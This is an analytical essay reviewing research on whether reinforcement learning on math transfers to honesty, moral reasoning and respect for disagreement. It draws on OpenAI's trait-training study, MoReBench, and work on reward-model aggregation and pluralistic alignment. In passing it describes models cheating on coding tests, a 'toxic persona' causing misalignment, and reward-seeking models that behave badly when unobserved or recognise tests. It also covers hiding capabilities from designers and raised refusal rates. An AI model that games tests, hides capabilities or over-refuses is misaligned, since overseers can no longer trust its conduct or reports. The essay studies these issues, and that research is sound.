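A larger experiment from OpenAI rewarded conduct that no program can check. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues described 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about irreversible harm and fairness. They had a language model generate realistic conversations to test each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law, engineering and mathematics. Each conversation came with a rubric for a good response. In one, a user asks for a confirmed account of an airstrike, but the only sources are activists and local videos. A good response separates what is known from what people allege.

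Jagadeesh and colleagues then continued an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning in several runs, each with the same amount of computation. The baseline run used only OpenAI's standard training data. In the other runs, 5% of the data came from the new conversations.

| Conversations in the 5% | Reward | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 outside tests |
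| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health |
| All except health and science | Beneficial traits | Better on tests of health and mental health |
| All domains | General helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 tests |

In the run with all domains, results on the 53 outside tests improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The tests covered deception, reward hacking, harmful requests and medical advice, and many came from other research groups.

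The health-only run is the best evidence of spread between domains. The model learned about honest medical advice, and its scores on tests outside health rose by an average of 11.3 points. For example, on coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for avoiding the cheat rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The 3.7-point gain on Betley and colleagues' test of general misalignment could easily be chance.

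The last row of the table separates the effect of the conversations from that of the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on a set of 10 tests, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. Exposure to difficult situations was therefore not enough without a reward that favored good conduct in them.

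That result matters for math training because a verifier rewards a correct number whether or not the model was candid about a doubtful step. It does no more to encourage candor than the helpfulness reward did. Mathematics was one of the 12 domains in the OpenAI experiment, but the rubrics there scored traits as well as answers. A math-only version of the health-only experiment would show whether rewarding honest conduct on math problems improves conduct elsewhere, but nobody ran one.

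### The idea that training selects a character

One explanation for why honesty about medicine would reduce cheating in code is that training acts on the model's general character. A model pretrained on a huge amount of human writing can imitate many kinds of people. Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model, which Jagadeesh and colleagues draw on, in which post-training selects one of these characters as the assistant and refines it. On this account, rewarding one behavior makes every character who would behave that way more likely, along with that character's other habits.

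A small calculation shows how this could work. Treat each training example d as evidence about which character c is speaking:

$$P(c\mid D)\propto P(c)\prod_{d\in D}P(d\mid c).$$

Here D is the set of training examples. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 99% on a helpful character and 1% on a malicious one. The helpful character puts an unrequested security flaw in 1% of its programs, and the malicious one does so in 50%. After one flawed program, the weight on the malicious character is

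$$\frac{0.01\times 0.5}{0.01\times 0.5+0.99\times 0.01}\approx 0.34,$$

and after two it is 0.96. If a teacher had asked for flawed code, both characters would have supplied it, and the weights wouldn't change. This matches Betley and colleagues' control. Training doesn't literally apply this rule, but the calculation captures the idea.

It also predicts that rewarding correct math answers should do little to favor honesty over dishonesty, because an honest character and a dishonest one are about equally likely to give the correct answer to a problem about a train's speed. Math training might favor care, since a careful character will get more answers right than a careless one. A malicious character is more likely to give deliberately wrong answers, which fits the harm that Wang and colleagues found.

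Wang and colleagues also looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and compared the features before and after training on bad advice. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misconduct of models trained on bad advice. Some of the reasoning models also described themselves in their written thinking as having a different persona, such as a "bad boy". This is better evidence than test scores alone, because the researchers changed the feature directly and the conduct changed with it. However, it supports only the account of harmful spread, and Jagadeesh and colleagues did not run this kind of test on their trained models.

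Dubiński and colleagues, however, found that their models could behave well in ordinary conversation and be broadly malicious when the prompt resembled the training data. If these behaviors come from different characters, one model has several, and small cues determine which one appears. A model could then be scrupulous on anything that looks like a math problem but behave differently when a user asks for advice.

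### Other explanations for the good results

The model trained on beneficial traits refused more often than the baseline, which could explain its gains. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time on everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. To check this explanation, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases in which both models answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

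That average overstates how far the trained conduct spread, because seven of the 20 tests measure the trained traits. On the other 13, the average gain is about 0.061. Two of those 13 measure scheming and deception in the model's written reasoning. On these two, the difference is practically zero for prompts that both models answered, so refusals may account for any improvement. Training also affected which prompts were refused and therefore left out of this comparison. Refusals explain part of the result but probably not most of it.

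Another possibility is that the model learned what graders like. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms a view of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model could do well on dozens of alignment tests, since it is often easy to guess which behavior scores well, and still behave badly when it thinks nobody is checking. It might also cheat on a coding task if it believed that only the test results counted.

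Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this with 16 tests built from real users' conversations, which look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The two published averages imply a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests. The real conversations may have left less room for improvement, or the model may have gained more on the other tests partly because it recognized them as tests. Either way, 3.6 points is the better estimate of the improvement users would notice.

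The results could also reflect chance differences between training runs, which the error bars don't capture because they reflect only variation among test samples. The trait-trained model also beat the baseline by 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. That is a surprising benefit from a small amount of training on conduct, and it could mean that the baseline run happened to turn out badly. But in that case, the run that rewarded general helpfulness should have beaten the baseline too, and it didn't. The health-only run and the run without health data also did better than the baseline, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

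The outside tests may also resemble the training more than they appear to. A test of deception in code and a rubric for truthful medical advice both reward honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this overlap as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits underlie many kinds of good conduct. Other evidence for such traits is modest, since scores on different alignment tests correlate only weakly across OpenAI's models. On this reading, the experiment shows one trait spreading to new subjects, but gives less reason to think that training in honesty would make a model kinder.

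### How lasting the effect is

To test whether good conduct survives later attempts to undo it, Jagadeesh and colleagues told a baseline model and a trait-trained model to act as a bad medical adviser, then measured their scores on five health tests. The baseline's average fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell less, from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't become unresponsive to instructions in general.

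They then fine-tuned the trait-trained model on harmful medical advice. Its score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, while a comparison model's fell by 0.46. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the difference can't be attributed to the traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might make existing conduct harder to change. If so, long training on math could help preserve whatever character a model already had, good or bad, without improving it. Comparing math training with trait training from the same starting point could show whether the resistance came from the traits or from reinforcement learning in general.

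### Whose idea of good conduct

All of the evidence for beneficial spread on this scale comes from one laboratory, OpenAI, which trained its own model, wrote the rubrics and built some of the tests. OpenAI has not published what was in the other 95% of the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was math or safety training. The effect might be weaker in a small open model, or in a base model that has not yet learned to act as an assistant.

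The traits also avoid the hardest part of value alignment. Few people want an assistant that invents citations or ignores the danger of stopping a medicine suddenly. A few traits are more debatable, such as one that favors "distributed voice" over decisions based on prestige, but most describe how to handle a question well, whatever the answer. In a blog post about the experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) say that the traits don't settle which values AI should have, and that this choice requires public deliberation. A truthful and cautious model could still take either side on whether doctors may help dying patients end their lives, and a higher truthfulness score wouldn't predict which side it takes.

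## Do models that are better at math reason better about moral questions?

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's training and measured the effects. Comparing finished models is much cheaper. Most developers publish math scores, so if models that are better at math also reasoned better about moral questions, anyone could use those scores to estimate how well a model reasons morally, without paying experts to read its answers. Medical researchers have long relied on stand-in measures like this and have worked out when they mislead.

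### A math score as a surrogate outcome

A surrogate outcome is an easily measured result that researchers use in place of the one that matters. A trial of a heart drug may take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers measure something that changes sooner, such as heart rhythm. A math score would be a surrogate for the quality of a model's moral reasoning.

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion. Testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For this to work, the surrogate has to capture any relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. Leaving out the timing of events, which matters in medical trials, the condition is

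$$P(Y\mid S,T)=P(Y\mid S).$$

Here S is the surrogate, Y is the true outcome and T is the treatment. Among patients with the same S, knowing who received the treatment shouldn't help predict Y. Likewise, for the chain from training method to math score to quality of advice to hold, models with equal math scores must do equally well on moral questions, on average, however they were trained.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic. A weaker surrogate can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms. Patients with more of these irregularities were more likely to die of heart disease, so regulators approved the drug. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

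Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and improvement in the surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. According to *Criteria for surrogate end points*, knowing the direction of the first two effects is not enough to predict the direction of the third.

### How two scores can rise together while training lowers one

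An invented example shows how this could happen with math and values. Suppose a model's math score S and value score Y depend on the developer's overall effort D and on whether the developer added a math-only training stage (T is 1 with the stage and 0 without it):

$$S=10D+8T,\qquad Y=3D-T.$$

Four developers release models.

| Developer | Effort D | Math stage T | Math score S | Value score Y |
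|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Birch | 2 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Cedar | 3 | 1 | 38 | 8 |
| Elm | 4 | 1 | 48 | 11 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.98. In a straight line fitted to the four models, the value score rises about 0.19 points for each point of math, so Birch might expect an 8-point gain in math to raise its value score by about 1.5 points. If Birch adds the stage, its math score does rise by 8, to 28, but its value score falls by 1, to 5. The two scores rose together across developers because effort raised both.

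To check Prentice's criterion, replace D with (S − 8T)/10, which gives

$$Y=0.3S-3.4T.$$

At any given math score, a model that had the stage scores 3.4 points lower on values, so the criterion fails. The stage itself causes only 1 point of that difference. The other 2.4 points arise because that model needed less overall effort to reach the same math score. Comparing finished models with equal math scores would therefore exaggerate the stage's harm to values.

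The criterion can also hold when math ability has no influence on values. If the stage raised Y by 2.4 instead of lowering it by 1, the term in T would vanish and the math score would predict values perfectly, even though effort and the stage would each act on Y directly. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* reports the criticism that Prentice's criteria do not account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

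The statistician Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways the paradox can arise, and each has a plausible counterpart here. The treatment may directly harm the outcome, as when math training makes a model less willing to admit ignorance. A third factor may affect both scores, as effort does in the example. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in one group while the surrogate affects the outcome only in another. For instance, extra math training might help only small models, while better reasoning improves moral advice only in large ones.

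### Fourteen models and a thousand dilemmas

The most direct evidence on real models comes from *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system must decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed each dilemma's list.

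Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, with negative weights for faults. In one dilemma, an AI system considers hiding how sophisticated its counseling chatbots are so that its designers will approve them. A response earns 3 points if it considers the system's obligations to the patients. Avoiding a fault earns the absolute value of its weight, and the score is the percentage of possible points earned. A response that meets a criterion weighted 3, misses one weighted 2 and avoids a fault weighted −3 earns 6 of 8 points and scores 75.

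*MoReBench* tested 14 reasoning models on 500 of the dilemmas, with another model as the judge. It compared the scores for the models' written thinking with their results on four benchmarks: AIME 2025 for math, LiveCodeBench for programming, Humanity's Last Exam for general reasoning, and Chatbot Arena for user preference. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, and the paper concluded that none of these benchmarks can predict moral reasoning.

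Fourteen models are too few to support that conclusion. The usual 95% interval around the highest correlation is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(0.216)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{14-3}}\right),$$

or about −0.36 to 0.67. A moderately strong link is therefore still possible, and so is a moderate link in the opposite direction. With 14 models, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.53 before it is statistically distinguishable from zero.

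Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the models come from only five developers and many are different sizes of the same system. All 14 are also reasoning models from 2025, so they are already good at math. Comparing only such models tends to hide a relationship that would be visible across a wider range, much as height predicts little about performance among professional basketball players.

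Some of the correlations also use a length-corrected score, which is the score per 1,000 characters. The smaller Qwen3 model had the highest uncorrected score, 70.3, but it wrote 3,691 characters on average, so its corrected score is 19.0. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 50.9 with 1,272 characters, and its corrected score is 40.0. Because the correction changes the ranking this much, the corrected ranking mostly reflects how short each model's reasoning is.

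### Thinking traces and final answers

The headline correlations are for the models' written thinking, or traces, not their final answers. *MoReBench* could score the actual traces of open models, but companies with closed models usually release only a summary, which may leave out points the model considered.

The difference is largest for Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces, the lowest of the 14 models, but 74.3 on its final answers, above the average of 72.3. The team contrasts this model's weak logic on moral questions with its fame in math and programming contests, and suggests that logical ability may not transfer easily. But the contrast holds only for the traces, which met 26.9% of the criteria for logical reasoning, such as explaining how conflicting considerations bear on one another. The final answers, which are what a user would read, met 67.5%, the fourth-highest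 figure among the 14 models.

Logical reasoning was still the weakest of the five areas on average. Traces satisfied 47.9% of the logical reasoning criteria and 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice. For final answers, the figures were 64.9% and 85.1%. The two sets of criteria may differ in difficulty, so these gaps don't show that strong math models lack logic on moral questions.

For final answers, the correlations with the four other benchmarks ranged from −0.115 to 0.429. The interval around 0.429 runs from about −0.13 to 0.78. These results weakly suggest a positive relationship but are also compatible with no relationship.

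The traces can affect what a model decides. In a follow-up experiment on 30 dilemmas, the team replaced three models' thinking with an expert's argument for the action the model had not chosen. The models then changed their choice 81 to 92% of the time. When the argument supported the model's own choice, they changed it at most 10% of the time. A company's summary of a trace is still a poor basis for comparing models.

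### Are the criteria too strict?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underrates models because they were given a different task from the experts. The experts listed everything a good response might consider, while the models wrote ordinary answers, for which they had to select and organize their points. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write criteria too, and checked how much of the experts' lists the models' criteria covered.

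On 100 dilemmas, lists of relevant considerations from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0% of the experts' content by weight, while the same models' ordinary answers scored about 68 to 72. Lists from four much smaller models covered 81.2 to 86.2%, although their answers scored only 53.5 to 58.4. Even a model with 3 billion parameters could apparently name most of the relevant considerations. If so, identifying them doesn't require the mathematical ability of a leading model. Using them in an answer may require something more, though a list is also easier to write because the considerations don't have to be weighed against each other.

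Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points found only in a model's list and 2,542 found only in the expert's. Most of the difference comes from general advice about reasoning well, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion. The experts had slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' unique points may not be moral considerations.

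Zhu and Lazar also object to how the criteria are worded. The experts were told to write criteria that most good responses would meet, but many of their criteria demand more. For example, a criterion may require a solution to be both "suitable and humane", so a response that covers only one of these fails. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite criteria that seemed too specific and had a second model review the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

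Making criteria more general is likely to raise scores, so a higher score doesn't show that the revised test is more accurate. The revised test may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten positive criteria, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4, which met 3,956. If nearly every model meets nearly every criterion, the test can't show whether models that are better at math reason better about moral questions. The *MoReBench* team could check whether the revised criteria still separate good moral reasoning from bad by applying them to the deliberately weak, middling and strong pieces it paid experts to write on 30 dilemmas.

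Those pieces also suggest what a good human score would be. Strong pieces of about 500 words scored 53 on average, and strong pieces by other experts arguing for the opposite action scored 55. The small difference is evidence that the criteria don't favor a particular conclusion. The models' final answers averaged 72.3, well above the experts' scores. The comparison is rough because the models usually wrote more, and longer answers can satisfy more criteria. But it supports Zhu and Lazar's main point that a score of 60 or 70 doesn't indicate poor moral reasoning by human standards.

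This dispute is about how well models reason on average, and neither side shows that math scores predict which models reason best. In Zhu and Lazar's tests with the original criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a tiny model, scored 69.7, and GPT-5.4, a leading one, scored 70.2. Such a small difference suggests that the test rewards a style of answer that developers can teach to models of almost any ability.

### Arguing well and choosing well

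Even a perfect measure of moral reasoning would not show what a model values. *MoReBench* compared 14 models' scores on its benchmark with the priority each model gave to 16 values, including truthfulness, care and freedom, when forced to choose between them. It found no statistically significant correlations. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a link, but the result fits the benchmark's aim of giving credit for good arguments on either side.

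A model's stated reasons can also differ from its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. A judge model assigned each response to one of Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86% of responses were in the top two stages, where his theory places about 20% of people. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17 out of 6.

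This leaves little room for any kind of training to raise the stage. Kasat and colleagues compared general chat models with models tuned for coding and for reasoning, and found no significant effect of training type (p = 0.065). This is weak evidence either way, because the p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and the 234 observations came from only 13 models.

They also found that some models gave high-minded justifications for choices that fit a lower stage. This mismatch between reasons and actions was smallest in two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. Reasoning training, much of it on math, may therefore help a model choose consistently with its own argument. But both models are also very large, so their size could explain the result. A model can also act consistently on a bad argument.

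### Do alignment tests agree with one another?

A math score could predict value alignment in general only if different alignment tests ranked models somewhat similarly. To check whether they do, Jagadeesh and colleagues collected scores for 13 OpenAI models before running their training experiment at OpenAI. The scores came from 33 alignment tests, including *MoReBench*, that covered deception, reward hacking, harmful requests, flattery and other conduct. For each pair of tests, they calculated a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

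The average correlation was 0.107. Shuffling each test's scores among the models 10,000 times, to see what chance would produce, gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of cases. The agreement is real in this set of models, but very weak. Some pairs agreed much more closely. A combined score for the traits that OpenAI later trained had a correlation of 0.84 with a test of deception. But two tests of reward hacking did not agree strongly, even though they were meant to measure the same thing.

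Jagadeesh and colleagues also used principal component analysis to look for a single dimension behind the scores. This method finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The best combination accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3 to 20.8% in shuffled data. It left more than 70% unexplained, so no single number, including a math score, could summarize how these models behave.

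They then removed the part of each alignment score that general ability could predict. They measured ability by averaging standardized scores for graduate-level science, contest math and software engineering. The mean correlation between alignment tests fell from 0.107 to 0.063, while the share of the best combination stayed about the same, at 28.8%. General ability thus seems to explain some, but not all, of the agreement between tests. Because the ability measure mixes math with two other subjects, it can't show how much math contributes.

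The remaining agreement could come from general improvement over time rather than a shared trait such as honesty. The 13 models are mostly successive versions from one company, which presumably improved its safety training from year to year. Newer models could then do better on many tests at once for unrelated reasons, just as overall effort raised both scores in the invented example. The shuffling doesn't account for this because it treats the models as interchangeable.

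### Is the gap widening at the frontier?

In late 2026, researchers disagreed about whether AI was improving as fast on open-ended tasks as on checkable ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported the same month that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

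Both could be right. If scores on checkable tasks rose from 50 to 90 while scores on open-ended tasks rose from 40 to 55, models would have improved at both and the gap would have grown from 10 points to 35. Whether the real gap is growing also depends on the scale used to compare the two kinds of task, and no scale is obviously right. METR's evidence mainly concerns skills useful for AI research. A research plan may be hard to score even when experts would eventually agree on it, so progress there is weak evidence about moral disagreements.

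OpenAI's own tests of conduct measure something closer to value alignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for traits such as truthfulness and fairness rose steadily from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking, though openness to correction and candor about uncertainty remained relatively weak. The models also became much better at math over this period, but OpenAI changed many other things between releases, so the math training may not be the cause of the improvement.

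## What changes when people disagree about the right answer?

Most tests of conduct so far reward qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as truthfulness. But informed people disagree about whether a doctor may help a dying patient end their life, and they still disagree after discussing it. Training that pushes a model toward the highest-scoring answer treats such questions like math problems, but the consequences are very different.

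### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A model starts out giving each answer half the time, and a developer rewards each answer with the share of people who prefer it, 0.6 or 0.4. By the reweighting rule that Cho and colleagues used for RLVR, where β is the weight on the KL penalty, the best policy gives A with probability

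$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-0.2/\beta)}.$$

The best policy gives A 60% of the time when the penalty weight β is 0.5, 88% when β is 0.1 and 98% when β is 0.05. With no penalty, it always gives A. When the penalty is small, the model therefore almost never gives the answer that 40% of people prefer, even though the reward reflects the split correctly.

In math, this concentration is the goal. If A is correct and B is wrong, the rewards are 1 and 0, and a β of 0.1 makes the model give A more than 99.99% of the time. A very small β, or none, is a sensible choice for math because nobody loses anything when the wrong answer disappears. But a developer who uses the same setting for a contested question removes the minority's view from the model's answers.

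The match at β = 0.5 doesn't hold for every split. With a 90/10 split, the same β gives A 83% of the time. A reward model trained on comparisons behaves a little differently, because its scores usually represent log-odds. A 60/40 split then corresponds to a gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, between the two scores. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, a β of 1 reproduces any split exactly, while a β of 0.1 again turns a 60/40 split into A 98% of the time. So a policy can keep the proportions in principle, but developers usually set β to limit reward hacking, and the best value for that may be far from 1.

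### How a reward model adds up people's preferences

Developers rarely know how many people hold each view. They collect individual comparisons from many people and train the reward model without data on who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard training method ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

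Borda count doesn't always favor the majority's choice. For example, there might be a third response, C, that is a clumsy version of B. The 60% who like A best rank the responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

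B now comes first, although 60% of people prefer A to both alternatives. A model trained to maximize this reward would move toward the minority's answer only because the comparisons included a response that nobody ranks first. A's supporters could prevent this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's count would then fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

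Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 20% of customers have low incomes and each gain 10 units of benefit from this information, while the other 80% each lose 1 unit to the inconvenience. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but answers that include the information lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

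If disagreement acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response, the reward model usually still ranks responses by average benefit. Giving less weight to intense preferences can also keep a small group with extreme views from dominating. None of this matters for a math problem with a sound answer key, because everyone who checks the answer correctly reaches the same verdict, so every reasonable voting rule picks the same response.

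As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The response itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined, so the method detected that the combined data mixed two standards. They then scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range. In one version, this reduced how often the reward model scored the harmful response higher on jailbreak prompts from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. In a related result on ordinary disagreement, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its reward model produced score distributions with several peaks more often when human raters were more divided.

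Such a model can flag a contested response, but reinforcement learning still requires a single score for each attempt. Using the low end of the range as that score gives weight to whoever would object most, which is another voting rule and has to be justified separately.

### What a pluralistic model would do

It isn't obvious that a model should give A 60% of the time, because someone who asks once would get a view chosen at random. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can respect disagreement.

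| Form of pluralism | What the model does | In the 60/40 example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | Explains the case for A and the case for B | Someone must decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Adopts a perspective on request | Gives B when asked to answer as B's supporters would | Broad labels can stereotype a group |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Gives A 60% of the time | Common but harmful opinions appear often |

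Maximizing reward directly conflicts only with distributional pluralism. If a response that explains both sides earns an average reward of 0.7, more than A or B earns alone, maximizing reward would produce an Overton-pluralistic model. Sorensen and colleagues expect this only to the extent that users like such responses, and they cite evidence that people prefer assertive ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead directly trains a single small model to present several perspectives.

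Steerable pluralism is the closest of the three to math, because naming a group can give a question a checkable answer. Nobody can check whether the government should give more help to people in need, but a survey can show which answer American liberals chose most often. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, used RLVR with GRPO to reward models for giving that answer. On a set of survey questions, Llama 3 8B chose the named group's most common answer 72.3% of the time after RLVR, compared with 67.7% after SFT and 53.5% before either kind of training. On moral dilemmas paired with a named value, such as a right to life, the scores were 81.1% after RLVR and 77.1% after SFT.

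This is good evidence that the method can teach a model about people's values when the training questions are about values, but not that training on math does so. The reward also erases disagreement within each group, since a group that splits 60/40 in favor of answer A counts as believing A.

### Can reasoning models predict disagreement?

A model has to recognize a disagreement before it can respect it, and ordinary post-training seems to make this harder. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion questions with those of people in several countries. In nearly every case, the answers of the version trained to be an assistant were further from the human distribution than those of its base model. For Gemma 7B and American respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions.

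In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that the damage depends on how divided people are. They tested 13 base models and their instruction-tuned versions on predicting how groups of people answer surveys, moral dilemmas and other questions. A score of 100 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than assuming people choose every option equally often. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed and lowered it where they were most divided. The effect switched from positive to negative at a normalized entropy of about 0.8. For a question with two options, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24, so a 60/40 question falls in the range where tuning lowered the score. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages.

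Math scores are weak evidence of this skill. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.48 with contest-math scores (95% interval about −0.34 to 0.88) and 0.94 with scores on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested what they call RLVR-style reasoning by comparing DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives with chat models built on the same base models. Each model had to predict what share of annotators would apply a label, such as whether a post is hateful or expresses a positive emotion. On items where at least a third of annotators dissented, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of matched comparisons. These are the average errors in the predicted share on those items, over five datasets.

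| Prompt | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, step-by-step reasoning | RLVR-style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.260 | 0.211 | 0.246 |
| Five examples | 0.243 | 0.238 | 0.264 |

The chat models did best when they reasoned first, so reasoning itself isn't the problem. Without examples in the prompt, the RLVR-style models even beat chat models that answered directly. But all six averages are poor, given that guessing 50% every time would be off by at most 0.17 on these items.

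Ni and colleagues suggest that training on questions with a single answer makes it harder for a model to represent several. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart disagreed, and found that the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the labeling guidelines the same way, while the chat models considered people's different backgrounds. Their suggestion is plausible, but four of the five reasoning models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output (SFT). Only the largest had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the study can't show how RLVR affects a model's ability to represent disagreement.

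Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared each model's predictions before and after it reasoned. They used questions that 100 people had each answered, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Reasoning brought the predicted distribution of answers closer to the human one in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a small amount. They then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On one dataset, the borrowed text accounted for about 99% of the variation in which answer ranked first, but only about 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution, while the model reading the text accounted for 83% of the variation in distance. Reasoning determines the top answer but largely preserves how the model already weighted the alternatives.

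A model can also consider many views and still reach too much agreement. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) finds more conflict between perspectives in the written thinking of reasoning models than in the output of instruction-tuned ones. Yet in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), simulated groups overstated human groups' consensus by 34.1 percentage points with the model in chat mode and 44.4 points in reasoning mode. The task had a logically correct answer, and the reasoning agents mostly moved toward it, which made them more accurate but less like the human groups.

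Newer models haven't solved the problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Sol, the survey records of a citizen panel that had debated whether to resume a construction project. All six had information about what the panel had recommended, but five still simulated opening opinions that differed significantly from those of the real members.

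### Rubrics as rewards

If no answer key exists, a developer can try to build something that works like one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, working from a reference answer. A judge model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

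Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and one about avoiding a pitfall 0.9. A math verifier is a rubric whose only criterion is that the final answer is correct.

Suppose someone writes about chest pain, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind. The essential criterion is to recommend emergency care. A response that meets only the other three earns 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. If the other attempts in its group score lower, GRPO will reinforce it. A model can therefore earn reward by covering many easy points while missing the essential one. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating, which avoids fixed weights and worked best overall.

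They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

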